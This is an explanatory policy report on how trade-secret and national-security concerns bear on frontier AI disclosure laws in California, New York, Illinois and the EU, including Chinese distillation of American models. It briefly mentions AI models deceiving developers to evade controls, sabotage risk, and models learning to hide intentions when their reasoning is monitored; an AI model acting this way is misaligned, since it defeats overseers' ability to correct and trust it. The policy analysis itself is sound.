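# Trade-secret and national-security costs of frontier AI disclosure requirements

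## What developers must disclose, and why some object

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2025, a handful of laws have required these companies to report how they test their models for serious dangers and what they do about the dangers they find. Such a legal duty is a disclosure requirement, whether the information goes to the public, a regulator or an auditor.

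Much of what the laws require began as voluntary practice. The major developers were already publishing safety documents when Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Legislators complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives another reason to make disclosure compulsory. Lawmakers may entrench policies that do not work if they regulate AI early, or leave people exposed if they wait, but compulsory disclosure at least produces evidence for writing better rules later. New York and Illinois have since passed laws much like SB 53, and the European Union has rules of its own.

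The three American frontier laws cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models well below the frontier. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

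### What the documents contain

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks. The California Legislature listed ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include:

- the thresholds at which the developer would treat a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, and the mitigations it then applies;
- its use of outside evaluators, meaning people or organisations it does not employ who test its models or review its safety claims;
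- the security around unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and the thing a thief would want;
- the risks from models that the company uses only internally.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

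A framework describes procedures, so a developer can satisfy this part of SB 53 without publishing any test results. The developer must then follow its framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The system cards and model cards that developers already publish count as transparency reports if they contain this information.

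A risk report is longer, and in it the developer argues, with evidence, how large the risks from its models are. An early example was Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, in which the company rated the risk very low but not negligible. None of the American laws requires a document under that name. The closest requirement is for a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models. The developer must send this summary to a state agency, not to the public, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

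Developers must also send incident reports to government. These short reports give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that kills or injures. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the deception category requires no actual harm, so a developer need not report stolen weights to California under SB 53 if the theft hurts no one. Legislators narrowed the categories in this way to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee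 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

The training-data summary comes from a different statute, AB 2013 (now California Civil Code section 3111), which has a much wider reach. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 1, 2022, with a few exemptions, including one for systems built for defence and available only to a federal entity. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets covering twelve items. These include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (which can be a range), whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data.

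### Who receives what, and from when

| Law | What the developer must disclose | To whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report with each new model | Public | January 1, 2026 |
| | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; internal-use risk summaries (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Training-data summary | Public | January 1, 2026 |
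| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report | Public | January 1, 2027 |
| | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; internal-use risk summaries and a statement of ownership and contacts (large developers) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework; redacted report of a yearly independent audit (large developers) | Public | January 1, 2028 |
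| | Transparency report | Public | 2027 or 2028 (unclear) |
| | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
| | Internal-use risk summaries (large developers) | Emergency management agency | 2027 or 2028 (unclear) |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Public | August 2, 2025 |
| | Technical documentation, on request; serious incidents (systemic-risk models) | AI Office | August 2, 2025 |
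| | Information needed to build on the model | Businesses that do so | August 2, 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safety framework and a risk report for each systemic-risk model | AI Office; summaries to the public where necessary | August 2, 2025 |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline and require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

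The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) explicitly starts the framework and audit requirements in 2028 but gives no start date for transparency reports or internal-use summaries. The Act as a whole takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Another law firm's summary, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), puts transparency reporting in 2028. That reading is plausible because the risk summaries in a transparency report describe assessments made under a framework that need not exist until then, but a cautious developer would still prepare for 2027.

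New York's law has changed substantially since it first passed, so older guides to it are misleading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the rewrite, lists penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the maximums are now $1 million and $3 million. The final text closely follows California's, but some differences matter for secrecy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's need only describe how it "approaches" them. The new office may also consider additional publication requirements by regulation, so New York's duties could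 grow without another vote of the legislature.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU AI Act's disclosure duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models placed on the market from that date, but the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act but left these dates unchanged. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

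The larger difference is who receives the disclosures. California makes developers publish them, while the EU has developers report to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025). That is broadly right. The main exception is the training-content summary, which the EU requires developers to publish.

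### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American state and federal statutes and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets all use some version of this test. A frontier developer's trade secrets could include the proportions of its training data mix, the order of its training stages, or the knowledge that a promising technique fails. A trade secret needs no registration and has no fixed term. Unlike a patent, it does not stop a rival from using the same method if the rival finds it independently or works it out from a product bought on the open market.

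A trade secret is protected only while it stays secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. A developer that posts a training method on its website, even because the law requires it, cannot regain protection by deleting the page. But it loses protection only for what the page reveals, so a company can disclose that it filters its training data for weapons-related material and still keep the filter secret. Filing information with an agency that must keep it confidential need not end protection.

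### The two objections

Both objections predate the laws. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report included pages of test scores but omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing concern at the time.

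GPT-4 has long been superseded, and no law at the time required OpenAI to publish the details it withheld. But the list of those details is still useful for checking what current laws require. SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois do not require developers to disclose them. AB 2013 requires an outline of the training data. The EU Act requires developers to record the architecture, parameter count, training method and computing power in technical documentation that the AI Office, but not the public, can request.

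The commercial objection rests on the fact that a training method takes far more work to find than to use. A developer may spend months and a great deal of computing power learning that one approach beats another, and a rival can learn the same thing from a paragraph. Publication cannot be undone, and competitors abroad or below the revenue threshold can read everything the large developers post while publishing little or nothing themselves. Details that look harmless one at a time may add up, since a rival's engineers will read every framework and transparency report together. The objection also applies to safety work, because a good test for dangerous abilities is expensive to build and a company has less reason to build one if it must give it away on completion.

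The national-security objection concerns harm to people other than the developer, so it applies even when the developer is willing to disclose. Foreign competitors can read anything published online, and a method that saves a domestic competitor six months saves them the same. Details about a model may also help someone steal its weights or copy its abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Less detailed disclosures can help attackers too. A framework has to describe how the company protects its weights, which could help someone trying to steal them, and a candid account of which safeguards failed in testing shows malicious users which weaknesses to exploit. Some findings about biological weapons are information hazards, true information that does harm by spreading, regardless of who publishes it or why.

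California's legislators accepted part of this objection. They exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public-records law because they found that the contents "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists dropping that provision among the changes made for opponents, and the Future of Privacy Forum says lawmakers also dropped requirements to disclose testing. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill in September 2025, while Anthropic, which would have to comply with it, supported it.

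SB 53's publication requirements have therefore already been narrowed once in response to these objections, and developers may still redact specific passages before publishing. New York and Illinois also allow redaction. AB 2013 was not narrowed in this way. As Conventus Law points out, it has no provision for trade secrets and does not define "high-level". The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court.

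Neither objection tells against disclosure as such. Each applies to particular facts in front of particular readers, and a rule-maker has to work through it item by item:

1. Would publishing this item reveal a trade secret, or only something that rivals already know or could not use?
2. Would it give a foreign rival or an attacker real help beyond what they can learn elsewhere?
3. If there is a danger, would a summary tell the public enough without the raw evaluations and training details?
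4. What may the developer redact, and what must it tell readers about the gap?
5. Should a regulator receive the full version in confidence, and can it keep that version safe?
6. Should outside evaluators read the unredacted record, and how freely may they report what they find?
7. Would the rule survive a trade-secret challenge in court?
8. How large are the costs that remain, and which of the protections reduce them?

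## Judging a claim that disclosure would reveal trade secrets

A developer can claim that something it wants to withhold is a trade secret, and readers who have not seen it cannot check the claim. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that nobody should accept such a claim without scrutiny, because secrecy that protects an investment can also hide bias or poor work. They write about the algorithms that companies and agencies use to make decisions about people, such as job and loan applicants. If such an algorithm makes errors that affect some groups more than others, they would presume that further disclosure is warranted and leave the company to rebut that presumption. Frontier safety documents have no comparable warning sign, so a rule-maker has to question each item directly.

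### Five questions about each item

1. Is it still secret? Look in the developer's own papers, system cards and interviews, in rivals' publications, and in the product itself. Federal law excludes anything that competitors could readily work out by proper means, such as testing a product they bought. California's statute leaves that exclusion out of its definition, so a developer may do better under state law.
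2. Is it valuable because competitors lack it? A failed safety test can embarrass a developer without being a trade secret, if the developer fears only the reaction of customers or regulators. Knowing that an expensive technique does not work can qualify, since a rival would otherwise pay to learn the same thing.
3. Would the required level of detail reveal it? Judge the sentence that the developer would have to write, not the topic. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to describe their testing and mitigations "in specific detail". The signed law asks only how they "approach" those topics, which a developer can usually explain without giving away a method.
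4. How soon would competitors learn it anyway? Disclosure costs the developer only the time between the date rivals could copy the item and the date they would have found it themselves.
5. What would readers lose without it? Name the reader and the decision. A business building on a model needs to know which risks the developer left for it to handle, while a regulator needs to know whether existing safeguards are enough.

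If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the trade-secret claim fails. If all three answers are yes, the other two help decide whether to publish the item, delay it, publish less detail or send it to a smaller audience.

### Why companies stay silent

Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the loss a company suffers when others use what it discloses. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out the model that the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. In the model, a manager privately learns something about the company's value and either discloses it truthfully or says nothing, and investors then set a price. If disclosure has no cost, investors assume the worst of a silent company, so every company whose news is better than the worst discloses it.

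Verrecchia added a cost that the company pays whenever it discloses. A company may then stay silent because its news is bad, or because its news is good but not good enough to justify the cost. Investors cannot tell which, so they mark a silent company down less than they would if disclosure were free, and the manager withholds any news below some threshold. Verrecchia proved that for any positive cost there is exactly one such threshold in equilibrium, and that it rises with the cost.

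A simplified version with made-up figures shows why. Suppose a company may be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and disclosure costs c. If all companies worth less than x stay silent, investors price a silent company at the average, x/2. A company worth exactly x gets x − c by disclosing and x/2 by staying silent. The cutoff is where these are equal, so x = 2c. Companies worth less than 20 therefore stay silent if disclosure costs 10, and those worth less than 60 stay silent if it costs 30. Verrecchia's version uses a bell curve and allows for investors who dislike uncertainty, but the logic is the same.

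A developer with a real trade secret and a developer with a bad safety test result may both keep quiet, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. A requirement to disclose applies to both, but it harms the one with the secret.

Delayed disclosure is ambiguous in the same way. Zhu notes that the proprietary cost may fall over time, which would lead a manager to release later what was too costly to release at once. But a manager may also withhold bad news in the hope that good news will offset it. The basic model also assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the news is. This fits frontier AI badly, since rivals most want to read about a developer's best discoveries. Verrecchia's variant in which the cost grows as the news departs further from expectations probably fits better.

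In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. This paradox is why a developer cannot easily sell a method instead of hiding it, and why it could not recover its costs by licensing a method that the law had made it publish. Regulators face a similar difficulty because they may have to read an item to decide whether it is a secret. Companies that trade in information get around the paradox by making the buyer sign a confidentiality agreement first, and a regulator with a legal duty of confidence can review an item in much the same way.

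### Putting a figure on the loss

A rough estimate of the developer's loss multiplies three numbers:

expected cost = value of one month's lead × chance that the disclosure reveals the item × months of lead lost

The months of lead a developer loses through disclosure equal the time rivals would have needed to find the item themselves, minus any delay before publication, minus the time they need to copy it. If the result is negative, the loss is zero.

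The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a new training technique, and each month that rivals lack it is worth $20 million to the developer. Rivals would find it on their own nine months after the model's release, or could copy it within three months of reading a usable description. A one-sentence summary has a 5% chance of giving the technique away, and a full account has an 80% chance.

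| What the developer publishes | Chance of revelation | Months of lead lost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summary at release | 5% | 6 | $6 million |
| Full account at release | 80% | 6 | $96 million |
| Full account at release, if rivals would have found the technique in four months | 80% | 1 | $16 million |
| Full account six months after release | 80% | 0 | $0 |

Reducing the detail and delaying publication both sharply reduce the harm to the developer. The harm depends just as much on when rivals would have found the technique themselves, which nobody knows for certain. A developer has every reason to estimate a late date, since that makes the harm look larger. It also knows more than anyone about what a month's lead is worth, so a rule-maker should ask for supporting evidence, such as what the research cost and how many employees can see the results.

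The risk of revealing something valuable grows with the number of items a developer publishes. If each of ten items has an independent 5% chance of revealing something valuable, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A developer may therefore have a stronger case against publishing a whole document than against publishing any one line of it.

The estimate covers the developer's loss, which is not the same as the public's. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a competitor may free-ride on what it learns but may also build something better. The public loses if developers do less research because they cannot keep the results to themselves, or cut corners on safety because their lead has shrunk.

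### How secrets reach domestic competitors

Rivals learn a good deal about each other's technology without disclosure laws. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for a 1985 paper and found that details of a new product or process generally reached competitors within about a year. Competitors learned them from staff who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, and by taking products apart. The survey is old and covers manufacturers. A year is also a long time in frontier AI, so a secret that leaks within that time may still have given its owner a valuable lead.

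Developers can learn what competitors know by hiring their staff, especially in California, where several of the largest developers are based. The state refuses to enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Departing engineers may take their general skill and experience, but not confidential files, and the lawsuits tend to be about files. Waymo, Google's self-driving affiliate, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that a former engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before founding a company that Uber then bought. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million.

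In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that the company was hiring xAI's staff to obtain its trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI because it described the actions of departing employees but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

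Source code and internal files reveal far more than a published safety framework, so these cases suggest that departing employees are a greater risk than SB 53 to a developer worried about domestic rivals. But the cases cannot show that publication does little harm, because a rival that learns something from a public document has broken no law, and no lawsuit would record it.

The fourth question is easier to answer if one knows who built the item and where those people work now. Former employees still owe a duty of confidence, so their departure does not prove that a rival has the secret, but it makes it less plausible that the company has a long lead left.

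In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that employees could abuse SB 53's whistleblower protections in ways that damaged trade secrets. The risk looks small because the law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to competitors or the press. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed.

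### Six items put to the test

Total training compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model, is hard to defend as a trade secret, because rivals can already estimate it and the total doesn't show them how to use that computing power. A developer that files under SB 53 as a frontier developer confirms that it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or intends to, and rivals can estimate the total more closely from its chip purchases and prices.

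How a developer divides its computing power is more sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what share of their internal use goes to models that do privileged work, such as AI research and maintaining core systems. A rising share would show outsiders that the company is automating its research, but the paper acknowledges that the figure could also expose research strategy. It suggests publishing a normalized or high-level figure and giving raw quantities, such as processor hours, only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. The paper also proposes that developers disclose whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one. Because this could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, it suggests telling auditors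 and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

Readers of a disclosure about data filtering want to know whether the developer removed dangerous or illegal material and how well the removal worked. A rival would want the filtering rules, the software that applies them and the proportions of the data that remain. A developer can usually report the purpose and results of a filter without revealing any of these. A list of data sources is harder to disclose safely, because a rival could use it to find the same data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why outsiders need to know how developers obtain data: it may include child sexual abuse material, attackers may have tampered with it, its owners may not have consented, or one company may have licensed it exclusively. xAI argues in court that even the summary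 required by AB 2013 would reveal its secrets.

Training methods have the best claim to protection, and most readers can judge a model's risks from its behavior without knowing how it was trained. But some methods themselves affect risk. As Bommasani and colleagues report, OpenAI researchers found that a model may learn to hide its intentions if its developer monitors its written reasoning during training. Anyone who relies on that reasoning to catch misbehavior needs to know whether the developer trained the model this way, and the developer can tell them in a few words that reveal very little.

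Evaluation scores on a released model are rarely secret. Developers advertise the good ones, and anyone with access to the model can rerun a public test. There is more reason to keep a private test's questions secret, because publishing them lets developers train on the answers, which ruins the test. An unreleased model's scores can also show rivals how far ahead its developer is. Charnock and colleagues still suggest that developers report internal models' scores on two public tests, RE-Bench for AI research tasks and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model before releasing it, which makes it harder to argue that doing so would be too damaging for any developer.

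Deciding which details of a safeguard to disclose is mainly a security question, because disclosing some details protects the public and disclosing others would help an attacker. The commercial case for secrecy is weaker. A classifier that blocks requests for weapons instructions may be expensive to build, and a rival that copies it saves money, but the public benefits when the rival's model becomes safer. A company can give readers most of what they need by publishing what a safeguard is meant to stop and how it performed in testing, while keeping the training data and exact settings private.

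#### Why research speed-up is the hard case

The sixth item is how much faster a developer's AI research goes because its own models help with the work. If the models double the pace, a dangerous ability that the company expected in a year may arrive in six months, before the safeguards are ready, so regulators and the public have a strong reason to want the figure.

Competitors want a developer's speed-up figure because it would tell them whether moving staff and computing power into automated research pays off, and how urgently they need to follow. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use, its rivals may feel compelled to speed up their own research. Publishing a speed-up figure could have the same effect, adding to the risk it was supposed to help people judge.

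For most of the other items, a developer can publish the result and keep the method from rivals, but here the result itself is valuable to rivals as well as readers. A number alone is also of little use to a careful reader, who needs to know how the company measured it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from its Mythos Preview model. That does not mean research advanced four times as fast, since an engineer who writes code more quickly may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. To work out the effect on research, an outsider would need to see which tasks the models do, how much human review remains and where computing power is the bottleneck, and a rival would learn a lot from the same evidence.

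Delay works badly for this item because judging risk requires a current figure. A company would probably serve the public best by promptly publishing a broad range with a clear definition and giving the evidence behind it to someone who can check it in confidence. Anthropic can hardly call its fourfold figure a secret after publishing it. But Verrecchia's model gives a reason not to rely on figures that companies volunteer, because companies tend to publish when the news helps them more than disclosing it hurts them.

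### Safety research that became a product

Objectors can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback as one case in which published safety research became commercially valuable. In this method, people choose the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the main system is trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are too hard to write down as a formula, and OpenAI presented the work as a step towards safe AI.

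By 2022 the method was central to commercial chatbots. OpenAI reported that year that people preferred answers from a language model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. It used much the same method to build ChatGPT, released that November, and its competitors adopted similar techniques for their own chatbots. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, was chief executive of one of those competitors, Anthropic, so the knowledge had spread through staff moves as well as publication.

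The case shows that a developer may not know what its safety research is worth when publishing it. In 2017 nobody could have sensibly valued a month's lead in a technique for teaching simulated robots. A rule that forced developers to publish safety methods in full could therefore cost them far more than anyone expected at the time of publication.

This example is weaker evidence against the laws now in force, because OpenAI and DeepMind published voluntarily and disclosed the method itself, which SB 53 does not require. The paper's lead author, Paul Christiano, argued in 2023 that the technique had mattered less commercially than critics supposed, since simpler training on examples worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted something similar anyway. Christiano has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is fair to apply the fourth question this way. Keeping the method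 secret would also have slowed other groups' safety work.

### What industry asked for, and California's reply

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 largely because of how much detail developers would have to publish in a fast-moving market. In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, the group argued that this "erodes a developer's ability to maintain a competitive edge" and that even a note explaining a redaction could reveal business strategy. The group did not identify any specific secret in its letter that the bill would have exposed.

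The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter from a group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also objected to outside audits. It warned that auditors often need confidential business information and that the bill did not protect trade secrets in the summary that would go to the Attorney General. The objection to auditors' access is reasonable, but the complaint about the summary was overstated, because the amendments the committee had set out in July exempted audit summaries from public-records requests and barred the Attorney General from publishing trade secrets taken from them. Legislators dropped the audits anyway, but Illinois has since adopted them, so the objection to auditors' access still applies there.

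Other groups would accept a narrower law. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked that developers be allowed to rely on their existing model cards, with only a high-level summary of evaluations and any outside assessments. It also wanted developers to be able to redact any confidential or proprietary information, not just trade secrets and security details. That would have made the first two questions of the test largely irrelevant, because a company can mark almost anything confidential. After the September amendments, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the reduced detail but still preferred a law that didn't require any trade secrets to one that made developers justify their redactions.

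Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a narrow transparency plan in *Time* in October 2024. Developers would disclose major new capabilities when they first saw them, the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their arguments that the models are safe. The plan would also protect whistleblowers. Developers would not have to reveal how they achieved a capability, though rivals would still learn early that it was possible.

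In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their disclosures to compete. If every large developer has to publish the same things, each gives up less relative to the others. Anthropic had a commercial reason to argue this, because it was already publishing much of what the bill required and stood to gain if its rivals had to do the same. The argument is sound for competition among the companies the law covers, but it doesn't address competition from companies outside the law.

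Governor Newsom commissioned the California Report after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In it, Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can publish what their competitors already know at "minimal, if any, cost to competitive advantage". They say developers can give sensitive commercial information to the government instead, at little risk if the government keeps it secure. They also say reporting should not be expensive, because companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use.

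They also make a broader claim, that the industry is so far from the best possible balance between openness and secrecy that it could disclose more without giving up anything important. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they make public. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for how developers reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of models once in use. These scores show that developers withhold a lot, but not that releasing it would do them little harm. The index does offer some evidence that it might, because companies that release their model weights scored higher on average, especially on how they build their models. But those companies have chosen a different business, and publishing the same information may do more harm to a company that sells access to a closed model.

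The reply works well for information that competitors already have, provided someone can establish what they know. It is less helpful for information that competitors lack and the public needs, such as a figure for research speed-up. Giving that figure only to the government would protect the developer but leave out the journalists, academics and civil society groups who, as Bommasani and colleagues themselves argue, are often the first to spot harm.

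## Judging a claim that disclosure would harm national security

The national-security objection is about harm to other people, so a developer's reluctance to publish is not evidence of that harm. The phrase "harm to national security" covers four different events.

Anyone judging a claim that disclosure would harm national security should first ask which harm the objector has in mind, because different harms come from disclosing different items at different levels of detail. A foreign developer may learn a method, a foreign government may learn how capable a model is, an attacker may learn how the developer defends itself, or a malicious user may learn dangerous information.

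| Harm | Items that could cause it | Detail it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer learns a method | Training-data summary; accounts of training or safety methods | A description that engineers could follow |
| Foreign government learns how capable a model is | Test results; risk reports; research speed-up figures | One figure or sentence, if the model is unreleased |
| Attacker learns the defences | Security part of the framework; safeguard tests; incident reports | A specific weakness that still exists |
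| Malicious user learns something dangerous | Results of biological, chemical and cyber tests | Steps, materials or working attack code |

A foreign developer, like a domestic rival, needs a usable description of a method, and the three state frontier laws don't ask for one. But the methods that matter most are different. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so they would gain most from a technique that saves computing power. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). So a paragraph on efficient training deserves more caution than one on how a model learns to refuse requests.

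Test scores matter to a foreign government mainly before a model's release. The government could respond to them by spending more on its own AI, or use them to choose which company its spies should steal from.

Disclosing a specific weakness helps an attacker far more than disclosing a list of precautions. Bommasani and colleagues mention several measures for protecting model weights, including insider-threat detection and access controls, that earlier researchers had already catalogued publicly. A company tells a thief almost nothing by saying it uses these measures, but it shows a thief where to start if it says which one it has yet to install and on which systems. Similarly, an attacker trying to get past safeguards against misuse wants the prompts that succeeded in testing, and the percentage that succeeded is of little use. A regulator or outside evaluator who holds the full version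 of a disclosure also becomes a target.

An information hazard, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2011, is the hardest of the four to undo. Unlike a security hole, which a developer can fix after someone publishes it, the knowledge that a certain toxin works remains usable. But a warning rarely has to include instructions for causing the harm. In 2022 the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that it had set its drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, and that the model had proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The company withheld the molecules themselves. A developer can likewise report that its model helped novices get further with a dangerous task without saying which steps it helped with.

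### How foreign developers have gained from American models

Distillation is the best-documented route, and much of it is legitimate. American companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It describes a small example from 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen model further. The practice is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

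In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic complained that Chinese developers were covertly collecting their models' outputs, in Anthropic's case on a very large scale. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, as Taipei Times (2026) reports. According to The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees disguise where their requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within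 24 hours.

By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
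| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the counts are a poor way to rank the companies.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The developers got access through resellers, who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a resale service behind a shell company. The developers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. These traces can teach another model how to solve a problem as well as the answer.

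The security argument is that a model distilled from another gains its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. According to Lawfare, Anthropic also told lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies match the cyber abilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner.

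American officials largely share Anthropic's view. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said in April that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as common practice and said some American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless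 allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

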